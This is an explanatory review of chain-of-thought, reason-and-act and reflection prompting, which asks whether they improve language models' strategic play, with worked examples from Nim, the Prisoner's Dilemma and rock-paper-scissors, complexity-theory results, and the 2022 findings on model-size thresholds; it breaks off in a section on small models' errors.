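# Chain-of-Thought, Reflection and Reason-and-Act Prompting in Language Models, and Whether They Improve Strategic Play

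## Language models, model size and what counts as good strategic play

Chain-of-thought, reason-and-act and reflection prompting all make a large language model write out reasoning during a task. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes intermediate steps before its answer. In reason-and-act prompting, it alternates written thoughts with actions. In reflection prompting, it writes a critique of an earlier attempt, which it reads before trying again. Researchers have since applied all three to games, bargaining and other kinds of strategic play, where the result of a choice also depends on what others choose.

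Studies from 2022 found that chain-of-thought prompting helped mainly very large models, those with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Inferring from this that smaller models would gain little from such prompts in games conflates three questions: whether a prompt helps at all, whether its benefit depends on model size, and whether training can give a small model the abilities that a large one gets from its size. Separating these questions requires a few concepts from machine learning and game theory.

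### What a language model does

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones; a tokeniser might split "highest" into "high" and "est". The textbook treatment in van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues' *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) breaks the probability of a whole sequence into a chain of predictions, each conditional on everything before it:

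P(w₁, …, wₖ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

To produce text, a program picks the next token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again on the result. Anything the model has already written, including its reasoning, therefore becomes input for what it writes next. Because the pick is usually random, the same prompt can produce different moves on different runs, so experimenters have to repeat a prompt many times to learn how a model plays.

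The parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside the model that turn the input into probabilities. During training, the model predicts a token, a loss function measures the error, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Most training uses ordinary text, where the correct answer is the token that actually comes next. Fine-tuning is further training after that. It sometimes uses chosen examples and sometimes reinforcement learning, in which the model acts, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to produce whatever brought higher rewards. Van Duijn and colleagues note that reinforcement learning is attractive partly because recognising a good output is usually easier than writing one. Games suit it well because their rules already determine who won.

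Prompting does not change the model's parameters. A prompt is the text that the model receives, such as instructions, the rules of a game and the moves so far. It may also contain worked examples. Given "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", a capable model will continue with "dog" without being told to translate. Researchers call a prompt with such examples few-shot and a prompt without them zero-shot. In a game, the examples might be earlier positions, each with a good move and the reasons for it. What the model learns from the examples lasts only while they stay in the prompt, whereas the effects of fine-tuning last until someone trains the model again.

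Small changes to a prompt can also affect a model's results substantially. In some tests, reordering the examples shifted accuracy by more than 40 percent. An experiment that uses only one wording of "think step by step" is therefore stronger evidence about that wording than about chain-of-thought prompting in general.

A model also does not remember the previous round of a game on its own. A surrounding program, which van Duijn and colleagues call the harness, builds each prompt, reads the answer, keeps track of the state of play and calls any outside tools. Two studies can use the same model but give it quite different information through their harnesses.

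### What "small" has meant

In the 2022 studies, a small model had fewer than about 100 billion parameters. Google's PaLM, which produced some of the best-known early results with chain-of-thought prompting, had 540 billion. Recent experiments often use models with fewer than 15 billion. In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) describes five models at the bottom of the current range, with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, which the research institute Ai2 published for experimenters.

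Developers use the word "small" even more loosely. In its open Gemma 4 family, Google DeepMind calls the models with about 2 and 4 billion effective parameters "small" and those with 12 to 31 billion "medium". The company Thinking Machines uses "Small" in the name of a model with 594 billion parameters (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). According to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *刚刚，阿里Qwen3.8-27B开源！家用显卡可跑，能看图看视频* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.8 comes in a 27-billion-parameter version for home graphics cards and a 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship, nearly ninety times larger.

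A model's parameter count can be ambiguous. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which hold many blocks of parameters but use only a few of them for each token. One Gemma 4 model has 25.2 billion parameters in total but activates only 3.8 billion at a time, so it runs almost as fast as a 4-billion model. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini has 26 billion parameters in total and runs its middle layers three times for every token, so its active parameters can be counted in two ways. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) puts the active count at 5.4 billion if each pass is counted separately, or 3.1 billion if each distinct weight is counted once. Total parameters determine how much memory a model needs, while active parameters are a better guide to the computation behind each token.

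Most commercial models have no public parameter count. A researcher who compares a company's flagship with its cheaper "mini" version knows which costs more but can only guess at the ratio of their sizes. Such comparisons can help show whether better models gain more from a prompt, but they are weak evidence about the effect of parameter count.

A model's ability depends on when it was built as well as on its size. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, reports that its own 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scored 76.2 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, an open model about thirty times larger, scored 80.1. The gap was wider on a mathematics competition from February 2025, where the smaller model scored 74.0 and the larger one 90.0. Size still matters, but a threshold measured on 2022 models need not fall at the same parameter count now. It therefore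 makes sense to define a smaller model as one with few parameters for its time, and to give the actual count where it is available.

### Reasoning as a trained behaviour

The other large change since 2022 is that leading models no longer need a prompt to make them reason. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in September 2024, and by late 2026 it is standard to train leading models to reason. Users often choose how much reasoning the model does. The first piece of advice in Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide to one of the leading models of November 2026, is about which effort level to use.

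Many small open models now work similarly. Qwen3.5's 4-billion-parameter model writes out its thinking by default, but a setting turns this off. In Gemma 4, a marker at the start of the instructions turns thinking on, and removing it turns thinking off. This is useful for research because the same weights can play the same game with and without written reasoning. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared the two modes outside games. With reasoning off, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 used a quarter of the tokens and scored 37 on the firm's general index, 5 points lower than with reasoning on.

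A thinking mode differs from a chain-of-thought prompt because it turns on behaviour the model learned in training, whereas the prompt of 2022 had to elicit reasoning steps from a model with no such training. Adhinarta and colleagues examined a method that trains a model on predictions it made while shown the correct solution, and found that most of the reported benefit came from carrying thinking-mode habits over to the non-thinking mode. The usual baseline, "direct prompting", gives the model no instruction to reason first. If a current reasoning model has its thinking mode on, this baseline already contains a chain of thought, so an added instruction to reason step by step may show little effect.

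Google DeepMind instructs users of Gemma 4 to leave the model's earlier thoughts out of the conversation history, except while it is calling tools. In a game of several rounds, a model used this way sees its past moves without the reasoning behind them. Reflection prompting stores written lessons and shows them to the model again, which an ordinary thinking mode does not do.

### Two payoff tables

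Game theory describes a strategic situation by its players, the actions open to each, and the payoff each receives from every combination of actions. When the players choose at the same time, the situation can be written as a table and is called a matrix game. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each cell of the table gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
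|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other does. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is therefore Row's best response either way, and the same is true for Column. When both defect, neither can gain by switching alone, so mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, and the only one in this game. Yet both would get 3 instead of 1 if they both cooperated. Games with this structure are social dilemmas. They are a type of mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide.

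Rock-paper-scissors has no common interest to find.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| **Paper** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Scissors** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

The game is zero-sum because the payoffs in every cell add up to zero. Always playing the same action can't be part of an equilibrium, since the opponent can choose the action that beats it. The equilibrium instead uses a mixed strategy, which chooses among the actions at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. Then rock earns s − p on average, paper earns r − s, and scissors earns p − r. If these averages differ, a player can exploit the opponent by choosing the action with the highest average. They are equal only when r, p and s are each one third, so in equilibrium both players choose each action with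 probability one third.

One can calculate how much a player can lose by departing from equilibrium. A player who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each loses an average of a quarter of a point per round to an opponent who always plays paper. Equilibrium play loses nothing on average against any opponent, but it also doesn't take advantage of weak ones. It averages zero against someone who always plays rock, while paper would win every round.

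In both tables, the players know the payoffs but not each other's current choice. In many games, players know less than this. Chess players see the whole board, but a poker player must act without knowing the opponent's cards, and good play requires bluffing often enough that bets do not reveal the player's hand. A move that is correct in one position may therefore be part of a bad strategy if the player makes it every time.

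### What it means for a prompt to help

Experiments on language models in games use at least five measures of success. Wins, or points won, are the most natural measure, but they depend on the opponent and are also affected by failures that have little to do with strategy, such as forfeits for illegal moves. The share of optimal moves does not depend on the final result, but it requires knowing which moves are optimal. A computer can work this out exhaustively for noughts and crosses, while in larger games researchers rely on a strong conventional program. Closeness to equilibrium measures how much the players could still gain by changing their strategies. Depth of reasoning is the number of steps of "what will they expect me to do" that a choice reflects, which researchers estimate with level-k models. Joint payoff is the total that all the players receive.

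These can disagree, and the Prisoner's Dilemma shows how badly. Take two copies of an invented model, A and B, which play a single round and choose independently. Under direct prompting each cooperates 80 percent of the time. A chain-of-thought prompt leads a copy to work through the payoff table, and its cooperation falls to 20 percent. The payoffs above then give these averages:

| Measure | Neither copy has the prompt | Only A has it | Both have it |
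|---|---|---|---|
| A scores more than B | 16% | 64% | 16% |
| A plays its best response | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Total the copies could gain by each changing alone (0 at equilibrium) | 2.88 | 1.32 | 0.48 |
| A's payoff | 2.76 | 3.84 | 1.56 |
| Joint payoff | 5.52 | 4.68 | 3.12 |

The prompt quadruples A's share of best responses. It also brings play clearly closer to equilibrium, most of all when both copies have it, but it lowers the joint payoff in every case. A's own payoff rises if only A has the prompt and falls if both do. The win rate jumps in the middle column, then returns to exactly its starting value. An experimenter who tests the prompted model against a fixed opponent and one who lets it play against copies of itself could therefore report opposite results about the same prompt and both be correct.

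Which measure deserves the most weight depends on the purpose. In a two-player zero-sum game, closeness to equilibrium is a strong candidate, because an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least its equilibrium payoff on average against any opponent. There is no such general guarantee in mixed-motive games, and somebody who wants software agents to trade or share resources may care mostly about the joint payoff. Repeated play also changes what counts as a good choice, because even a selfish player may do better by cooperating now if defection would bring retaliation later.

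The table omits depth of reasoning because a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma cannot reveal it. Defection gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so a model can choose it without thinking about the opponent. Testing whether a prompt makes a model reason about other players requires games in which the best choice depends on what those players are likely to do.

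## How the prompts work, and what theory predicts

A Nim position with a single winning move makes it easy to see what each prompt adds. In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more objects from any one pile, and whoever takes the last object wins. Suppose a language model has to move with piles of 3, 4 and 5 objects. It has 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 legal moves, and only one of them wins against good play.

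To find that move, write the pile sizes in binary and add up each column without carrying, so that two ones make zero.

| Pile | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total without carrying** | **0** | **1** | **0** |

A player wins by leaving a total of zero after every move. Any move from zero changes one pile and so makes the total non-zero, and some move can always bring a non-zero total back to zero. An empty table also has a total of zero, so the player who keeps returning to zero takes the last object. Here the total is 010, so the player must flip the twos digit of one pile, which would turn 3 into 1, 4 into 6 or 5 into 7. Piles cannot grow, so the winning move is to take 2 from the pile of 3.

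Under direct prompting, the model reads the rules and the pile sizes and replies with a move. It might reply "take 1 from the pile of 5", which leaves 3, 4 and 4. This move loses because the opponent can remove the pile of 3 and then copy the model's every move on the two equal piles. A player choosing at random among the legal moves would find the winning move 1 time in 12. The model may have worked out its answer internally rather than guessed, but the reply doesn't show how.

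### Chain-of-thought prompting

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built their prompts from examples that each contain a question, a written chain of thought and an answer. They used the same eight hand-written examples for most of their arithmetic tests. In one, the question is how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3. An ordinary few-shot prompt gives only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought prompt first shows that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model then receives a new question and continues the pattern by writing its own steps.

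An example for Nim could use piles of 1, 2 and 4. It would write them as 001, 010 and 100, add them to get 111, flip all three digits of the 4 to get 3, and take 1 from that pile. Given this example and the piles of 3, 4 and 5, a capable model might write:

> 3 is 011, 4 is 100 and 5 is 101. The columns add up to 010. To leave 000, I must flip the twos digit of one pile. Changing 011 to 001 turns 3 into 1, so I take 2 from the pile of 3.

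The example makes the model write out steps and also teaches it the binary method, so a comparison with direct prompting would not show which of the two improved the play.

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that leaves out the examples and prompts the model twice. The first prompt gives the question and ends with "Let's think step by step", and the model writes its reasoning. A program then feeds the question and the reasoning back with an ending such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and takes the first number that follows. These prompts don't mention binary, so a model playing Nim has to recall the rule from its training or work through the moves case by case.

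Their results on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, help separate the two jobs. OpenAI's model text-davinci-002 answered 17.7 percent of the problems correctly with no examples or written steps, 33.8 percent with eight examples without steps, 78.7 percent with the step-by-step instruction and no examples, and 93.0 percent with eight examples that included steps. Most of the gain on this task came from writing the steps. The instruction did not clearly improve accuracy on two sets of commonsense questions.

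Wei and colleagues also tested whether extra text of any kind would improve the answers. In one variation the model wrote a row of dots, as long as the equation it needed, before answering. In another it gave its answer first and its reasoning afterwards. Both performed about as well as ordinary few-shot prompting. The order matters because the model produces text from left to right, so reasons written after a move such as "take 1 from the pile of 5" can justify the move but not change it.

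### Many chains, or a tree of them

A single chain may go wrong by chance. Self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, samples many chains for the same question, ignores their reasoning and takes the most common answer. With 40 samples, the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B on school mathematics problems rose from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. The method works if the correct chains agree and the wrong answers are spread out. In Nim, the right move could win the vote with 16 chains out of 40 if the other 24 were spread over several losing moves. But if most chains make the mistake of equalizing the piles, the vote will select that move. Voting also interferes with mixed strategies. If correct play in a poker position is to bluff one time in three, and the model's chains bluff at exactly this rate, a majority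 vote among 40 of them will almost never choose to bluff.

In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) had the model propose several possible next steps and rate each partial solution, while a conventional search program decided which ones to extend. They tested this on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player must combine four numbers to make 24. Each step was one equation, and the program kept the five best partial solutions. GPT-4 solved 74 percent of a set of hard puzzles this way, against 4 percent with a single chain of thought. The puzzle has no opponent, so one good continuation is enough, whereas a move in Nim is good only if no reply defeats it. From piles of 3, 4 and 5 there are 113 possible sequences of a move and a reply, and a search that kept the most promising ones would favour those in which the opponent blunders. To work in a game, tree-of-thoughts has to judge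 each move by the opponent's best reply.

### Reason-and-act prompting

All the methods so far leave the model alone with its own text. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, let it act while it reasons. They describe an agent that receives an observation o at each step and chooses an action a from a set A. Its choice depends on the context, which is everything that has happened so far:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ)

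ReAct expands the model's set of actions from A, the actions it can take in its environment, to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible pieces of text. An action from L, called a thought, doesn't change the environment or return an observation. It is added to the context, where it can influence later thoughts and actions. For question answering, the actions in A were searching for a Wikipedia page, looking up a phrase on it, and finishing with an answer.

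In Nim, the outside actions might be using a calculator and making a move. The harness carries out each action and adds the result to the context. "Xor" is the calculator's operation for adding binary numbers without carrying.

| Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| I should leave a binary total of zero, so I need the current total. | xor(3, 4, 5) | 2 |
| I need a pile that shrinks when I combine it with 2. | xor(3, 2) | 1 |
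| Reducing 3 to 1 means taking 2 objects. | take 2 from the pile of 3 | Piles are 1, 4 and 5 |

The calculator prevents arithmetic errors, but the model must still select the right calculation. A rules checker would prevent forfeits by rejecting illegal moves, such as taking 4 objects from the pile of 3, but it would accept all 11 losing moves. A complete Nim solver would supply the strategy, so an experiment with one would mostly measure whether the model can use a solver. The improvement from a reason-and-act loop can therefore depend more on the tool than on the model's thoughts.

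Acting also introduced errors. With PaLM 540B, ReAct scored higher than chain-of-thought prompting on a fact-checking test (60.9 against 56.3 percent) and slightly lower on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia passages (27.4 against 29.4 percent). Yao and colleagues examined a sample of HotpotQA failures by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56 percent of the chain-of-thought failures and none of the ReAct failures. Reasoning errors, however, accounted for 47 percent of the ReAct failures and 16 percent of the chain-of-thought failures. In one frequent error, the model kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions.

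Later work disputes that ReAct succeeds because of its thoughts. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports experiments in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. It attributes ReAct's success there to the close similarity between the worked examples and the task, and finds that even swapping in synonyms can affect the results. If this holds elsewhere, a prompt with examples from the same game may improve play mainly because the model imitates them. A fair test would give the baseline the same examples with the thoughts removed. Yao and colleagues ran such a baseline, and ReAct beat it by only about 2 points on both question sets.

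### Reflection prompting

The best-known form of reflection, Reflexion (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), has three components. An actor, which may use chain-of-thought or ReAct, attempts the task. An evaluator scores the attempt. A self-reflection model, also a language model, reads the transcript, the score and any earlier lessons, and writes a new lesson. The program adds the lesson to a memory, which the actor reads at the start of its next attempt. The cycle repeats until the evaluator accepts an attempt. To save space, the memory usually holds only one to three lessons.

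Suppose that the model has lost at Nim after leaving piles of 3, 4 and 4. It might write this lesson:

> I left two equal piles beside a third. My opponent removed the third pile and then copied my moves. I should not leave two equal piles beside a third.

The lesson is true, but it doesn't help much. It rules out only 3 of the 12 opening moves, so a player who chose at random among the rest would win 1 time in 9 instead of 1 in 12. The rule "Work out the binary total before every move" would be far more useful, but a model that has never learned it won't discover it from one lost game.

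A lesson can also be wrong. Shinn and colleagues point to the credit-assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which action caused a failure. Suppose the model opens with the only winning move, makes a mistake on its second turn and loses. If the critique blames the opening, the model will avoid that move next time. Against a weak opponent, the model may win despite a bad move, and the evaluator then has no failure to report.

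On HotpotQA, Shinn and colleagues found that a written reflection improved accuracy by 8 percentage points more than showing the model its previous attempt. Without reflection, their agents never solved a question they had failed on the first attempt. But the program checked each answer against the correct one between attempts, so the agent was told when it was wrong. Few real questions come with such feedback, although a game provides some through its result, which depends partly on the opponent. Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on the model's ability to evaluate itself and has no formal guarantee of success.

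### What written steps add to a fixed network

There is a mathematical reason to expect written steps to help on some problems. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from different positions in the text, and it processes all positions in parallel. A longer input adds work to each layer but doesn't add layers, so the number of operations the model can perform in sequence before producing the next token is fixed.

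Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain why theorists compare a transformer to a circuit of logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from an input to the output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, if the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. Each token a transformer writes joins the input for its next pass, so writing twenty tokens gives it twenty successive passes through the same layers.

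One example is a row of five cups and a list of n instructions, each of which rearranges them. Finding the final order requires combining all n rearrangements in sequence. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no network of fixed depth can do this for lists of every length. A model that writes out its steps can do it easily, because it can write down the order after each instruction and then needs to apply only the next one.

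*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a transformer's computational power grows with the number of steps it may write.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | At most the problems that need memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | Among others, every problem that requires tracking one of a fixed number of states, like the cups |
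| Any fixed power of n | Exactly P, the problems solvable in polynomial time |

Their central construction makes a transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, by writing one token per machine step. They credit Feng and colleagues (2023) with an earlier result for one problem in modular arithmetic. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a similar result for circuits: a transformer of constant depth and precision can simulate a circuit of T(n) gates by writing T(n) tokens. Once the transformer has written a gate's value, it can use that value as if it were part of the original input when computing later gates. This also suggests why the dots did not help in the experiment by Wei and colleagues. Dots give the network more positions to process but carry no intermediate result from one pass to the next.

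These proofs make several assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal let numerical precision grow with the logarithm of the text length. They also use an idealised form of attention that weights the selected positions equally and ignores the rest, and they slightly generalise the step that normalises values between layers. The theorems concern inputs of any length, but real models can process only a limited amount of text. Most importantly, the theorems prove only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them or that a prompt will make a trained model use them.

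In principle, a transformer can find the winning move in Nim without writing out any steps, because circuits in TC⁰ can add binary columns without carrying and check which pile would shrink. Writing out the calculation may still help a model that has learned each step but not how to do them all in a single pass.

According to the summary in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), chain-of-thought allows a transformer of constant depth to solve serial problems that would otherwise require proportionally many layers. Smaller models tend to have fewer layers, so in theory they have more to gain from writing out intermediate steps. This part of the theory gives no reason to expect that only large models benefit.

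### Why this does not promise good play

The last row of the table covers only problems in P, which some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and searching a game tree usually takes more than polynomial time. The row therefore doesn't imply that a model can play any game well if it writes for long enough. If a game offers 30 legal moves in each position, there are 30¹⁰ ways to play the next ten moves, or about 590 trillion, and each further move multiplies this by 30. No chain of practical length can list them all, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that even a polynomial number of passes through a large transformer is likely to be impractical.

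Nim also has a tree, but the binary rule makes searching it unnecessary. Most games people enjoy have no known rule of this kind. Players of these games examine a few promising lines and judge the resulting positions from experience. A model can do the same in writing, but how well it plays then depends on which lines it considers and how well it judges the positions, and the theorems cover neither. The theorems also concern questions with one correct answer for each input, whereas a game like rock-paper-scissors calls for a mixed strategy.

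### How errors accumulate

Each written step also gives a model another chance to make an error. As an illustration, suppose that each step is correct with probability p, independently of the others, and that any error makes the final answer wrong. A chain of k steps then gives the right answer with probability pᵏ.

| Reliability of each step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 74% |
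| 95% | 86% | 60% | 21% |
| 80% | 51% | 11% | 0.1% |

Now suppose that direct answers to the same question are correct 30 percent of the time. With a reliability of 80 percent per step, a ten-step chain cuts the success rate from 30 to 11 percent. At 95 percent reliability, the chain doubles it to 60 percent. The break-even point is about 89 percent. Larger models usually make fewer errors per step, so a chain-of-thought prompt could harm small models and help large ones even if reliability rises smoothly with size and no new ability appears at any particular point. (In reality, direct answers improve with size too, which shifts the break-even point.)

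If this is the main cause of the size effect, a fixed threshold such as 100 billion parameters has no special meaning. The break-even point depends on the length of the chain, the quality of the direct answers and how reliably the model performs the steps the task requires. A short calculation in Nim and a long plan in a board game could therefore have quite different thresholds for the same family of models. Training can also make the steps more reliable without adding parameters.

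Some evidence fits this picture. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that had led Google's LaMDA 137B to a wrong answer. In 46 percent, the reasoning was correct apart from a minor mistake, such as a slip in calculation or a missing step. The other 54 percent had major errors of understanding or coherence, which look less like one bad step in a good procedure. A formula with the same p for every step also misses that errors are spread unevenly along a chain. In the tree-of-thoughts experiments, Yao and colleagues found that about 60 percent of chain-of-thought attempts at the Game of 24 had already failed after the first equation.

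A single slip can lose a game of Nim. If the model writes 5 as 100 instead of 101, the total becomes 011, and correct reasoning from there leads it to remove the whole pile of 3. That leaves 4 and 5, and the opponent wins by making the piles equal. But in many tasks, one slip does less damage. The model may also correct a mistake later in the chain, a calculator can make some steps almost perfectly reliable, and a vote among several chains can outweigh occasional slips.

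### Two theories of when longer reasoning helps

Two papers from 2026 replace this all-or-nothing assumption with a more general one. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, treat a chain as a series of smaller questions. A rule generates each question from the original one and everything written so far, and the model answers it. To calculate 7 × 26, for example, the model works out 7 × 2 = 14, then 10 × 14 = 140, then 7 × 6 = 42 and finally 140 + 42 = 182. The chain helps by turning an unfamiliar question into familiar ones, so a model trained only on additions, products of single digits and multiplication by ten could solve this problem without having seen one like it.

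Their main inequality splits the model's expected error into two parts:

total error ≤ error from following a wrong path + error on the last question of the correct path

The second part is small if the last question resembles what the model learned in training. The first part is the cost of the chain, and how fast it grows depends on two numbers. Let φ limit how much the model's answer can change when a question changes slightly, and let δ limit how much the next question can change when the earlier text does. In the simplest cases, a chain of K questions amplifies small errors by a factor of

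1 + φδ + (φδ)² + … + (φδ)ᴷ⁻²

With 11 questions, this comes to about 2 if φδ is 0.5, 10 if φδ is 1, and about 113 if φδ is 1.5. As the number of questions increases, errors in these three cases stay bounded, grow linearly and grow exponentially, respectively. However, if φ is below 1 and δ is above 1, errors can grow exponentially even when the product is less than 1. Zhang and colleagues also prove that without such limits, a model can be arbitrarily close to correct on every question and still end up with a large error. Nim resembles this unstable case, because changing one binary digit can change the winning move.

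This confirms the warning in the illustration, but longer chains need not become steadily worse. The analysis has important limits, though, because it assumes a fixed number of steps, no randomness in the model's answers, and a suitable rule for breaking up the problem that is available from the start. The same method for dividing 7 × 26 into parts works for every such product, but finding a useful way to divide up an unfamiliar game may be the hardest part of playing it.

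In *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026), Takanami and Pehlevan study a much simpler system that they can solve exactly. A small attention model is given examples of a linear relationship, such as prices that depend on several features, and estimates its coefficients. Each "thought" is a revised estimate, which the model adds to its context and uses for the next revision. As the number of revisions grows, the error can fall exponentially, fall more slowly, level off above zero, or increase, which Takanami and Pehlevan call overthinking.

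These cases differ mostly in the variety of training tasks and the number of examples in the context. Below a certain variety of training tasks, each revision eventually makes the estimate worse. For training data without noise, the formula puts this threshold at 3.5 training tasks per coefficient when the context contains 2 examples per coefficient, and at about 1.6 when it contains 4. With fewer examples than coefficients, even a well-trained model stops improving at some point, because the context does not contain enough information. The model has the same number of parameters in all these comparisons, so two models of identical size can respond to longer reasoning in opposite ways, at least in this system. Experiments with ordinary softmax attention showed the same general pattern, but estimating coefficients is very different from deciding on a move in words.

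### Questions for experiments

Theory identifies which quantities matter but doesn't give their values. These results don't predict how reliably a 4-billion-parameter model converts payoffs into best responses, or whether a 500-billion-parameter model does it better by enough to matter. They also don't predict whether a model will notice its own errors, break a game into sensible parts, or write a lesson that helps in the next round. Researchers have to measure these by testing each model on each type of task.

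The theories also leave out the other player. In all of them, reasoning succeeds if it reaches the correct answer to a question. In a strategic situation, a chain can be correct at every step and still rest on a wrong guess about what the opponent will do. In a social dilemma such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who both reason correctly can end up worse off than if they had both cooperated.

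## Tests of the prompts across model sizes outside games

The belief that only very large models benefit from written reasoning comes from the original chain-of-thought experiments. Wei and colleagues concluded that the prompt improved results only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters. They found that smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than with direct prompting. Their detailed results support this conclusion for some models but contradict it for others.

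### The threshold of 2022

Wei and colleagues tested Google's LaMDA and PaLM and OpenAI's GPT-3 in several sizes each, and Google's UL2 and OpenAI's Codex in one size each. Their hardest arithmetic test was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take several steps. Chain-of-thought and direct prompts both contained examples, but the examples in direct prompts gave only the answer. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. Wei and colleagues presumed the sizes of the GPT-3 models.

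| Model | Parameters | Direct prompting | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 420 million | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| LaMDA | 2 billion | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
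| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

All seven models with fewer than 10 billion parameters lost accuracy, by at most 2.2 points. None of them solved even 5 percent of the problems when answering directly, so their accuracy couldn't fall much. The test was too hard to show whether a prompt would help a small model with easier problems.

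The table also shows that the prompt helped models with fewer than 100 billion parameters. The prompt tripled the accuracy of PaLM 62B, as it did for PaLM 540B. On GSM8K, it starts to help somewhere between 8 and 62 billion parameters for PaLM and between 8 and 68 billion for LaMDA. For GPT-3, that point could be anywhere between 6.7 and 175 billion, because the table has no GPT-3 model between those sizes.

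On easier tests, some small models gained too. PaLM 8B rose from 4.2 to 15.8 percent on the word problems of MultiArith, and from 55.1 to 75.2 percent on a test that asks whether a sentence about sport is plausible. PaLM 540B gained less on the sports test, about 15 points, partly because it already scored 80.5 percent without the prompt. Wei and colleagues also wrote that models could repeat a demonstrated procedure on new symbols only at around 100 billion parameters. Yet PaLM 62B correctly joined the last letters of two names about 85 percent of the time with the prompt, up from 7 percent with direct prompting.

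Parameter count is an even weaker guide to results across model families. With the prompt, GPT-3 6.7B and LaMDA 8B lost accuracy on all five arithmetic test sets, while PaLM 8B gained on four of them. PaLM 62B solved twice as many GSM8K problems with the prompt as LaMDA 137B, a model more than twice its size. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that size is often conflated with other factors, such as training compute. They suggest that differences in training data and architecture may also explain why gains did not carry over perfectly between families.

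The jump between GPT-3 6.7B and 175B, one of the most striking in the table, may also be partly due to newer training data. Kojima and colleagues note that the largest version, text-davinci-002, had fine-tuning data up to June 2021, while the data for the smaller versions ended in October 2019.

Kojima and colleagues tested 17 models, with between 0.3 and 540 billion parameters, to see whether the benefit of the instruction "Let's think step by step" also depends on size. Accuracy rose much more steeply with size when they added the instruction, in a pattern comparable to that for worked examples. PaLM 540B improved from 25.5 to 66.1 percent on MultiArith and from 12.5 to 43.0 percent on GSM8K. These results confirm that, on multi-step arithmetic, the largest models of 2022 gained most from written steps. However, the study does not isolate the effect of parameter count, because the models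 came from several families and only some had been trained to follow instructions.

### What the small models got wrong

Some causes of wrong answers after a chain of thought have little to do with reasoning. Wei and colleagues noticed that small models often gave no final answer that a program could read, because they repeated themselves or did not reach a conclusion.

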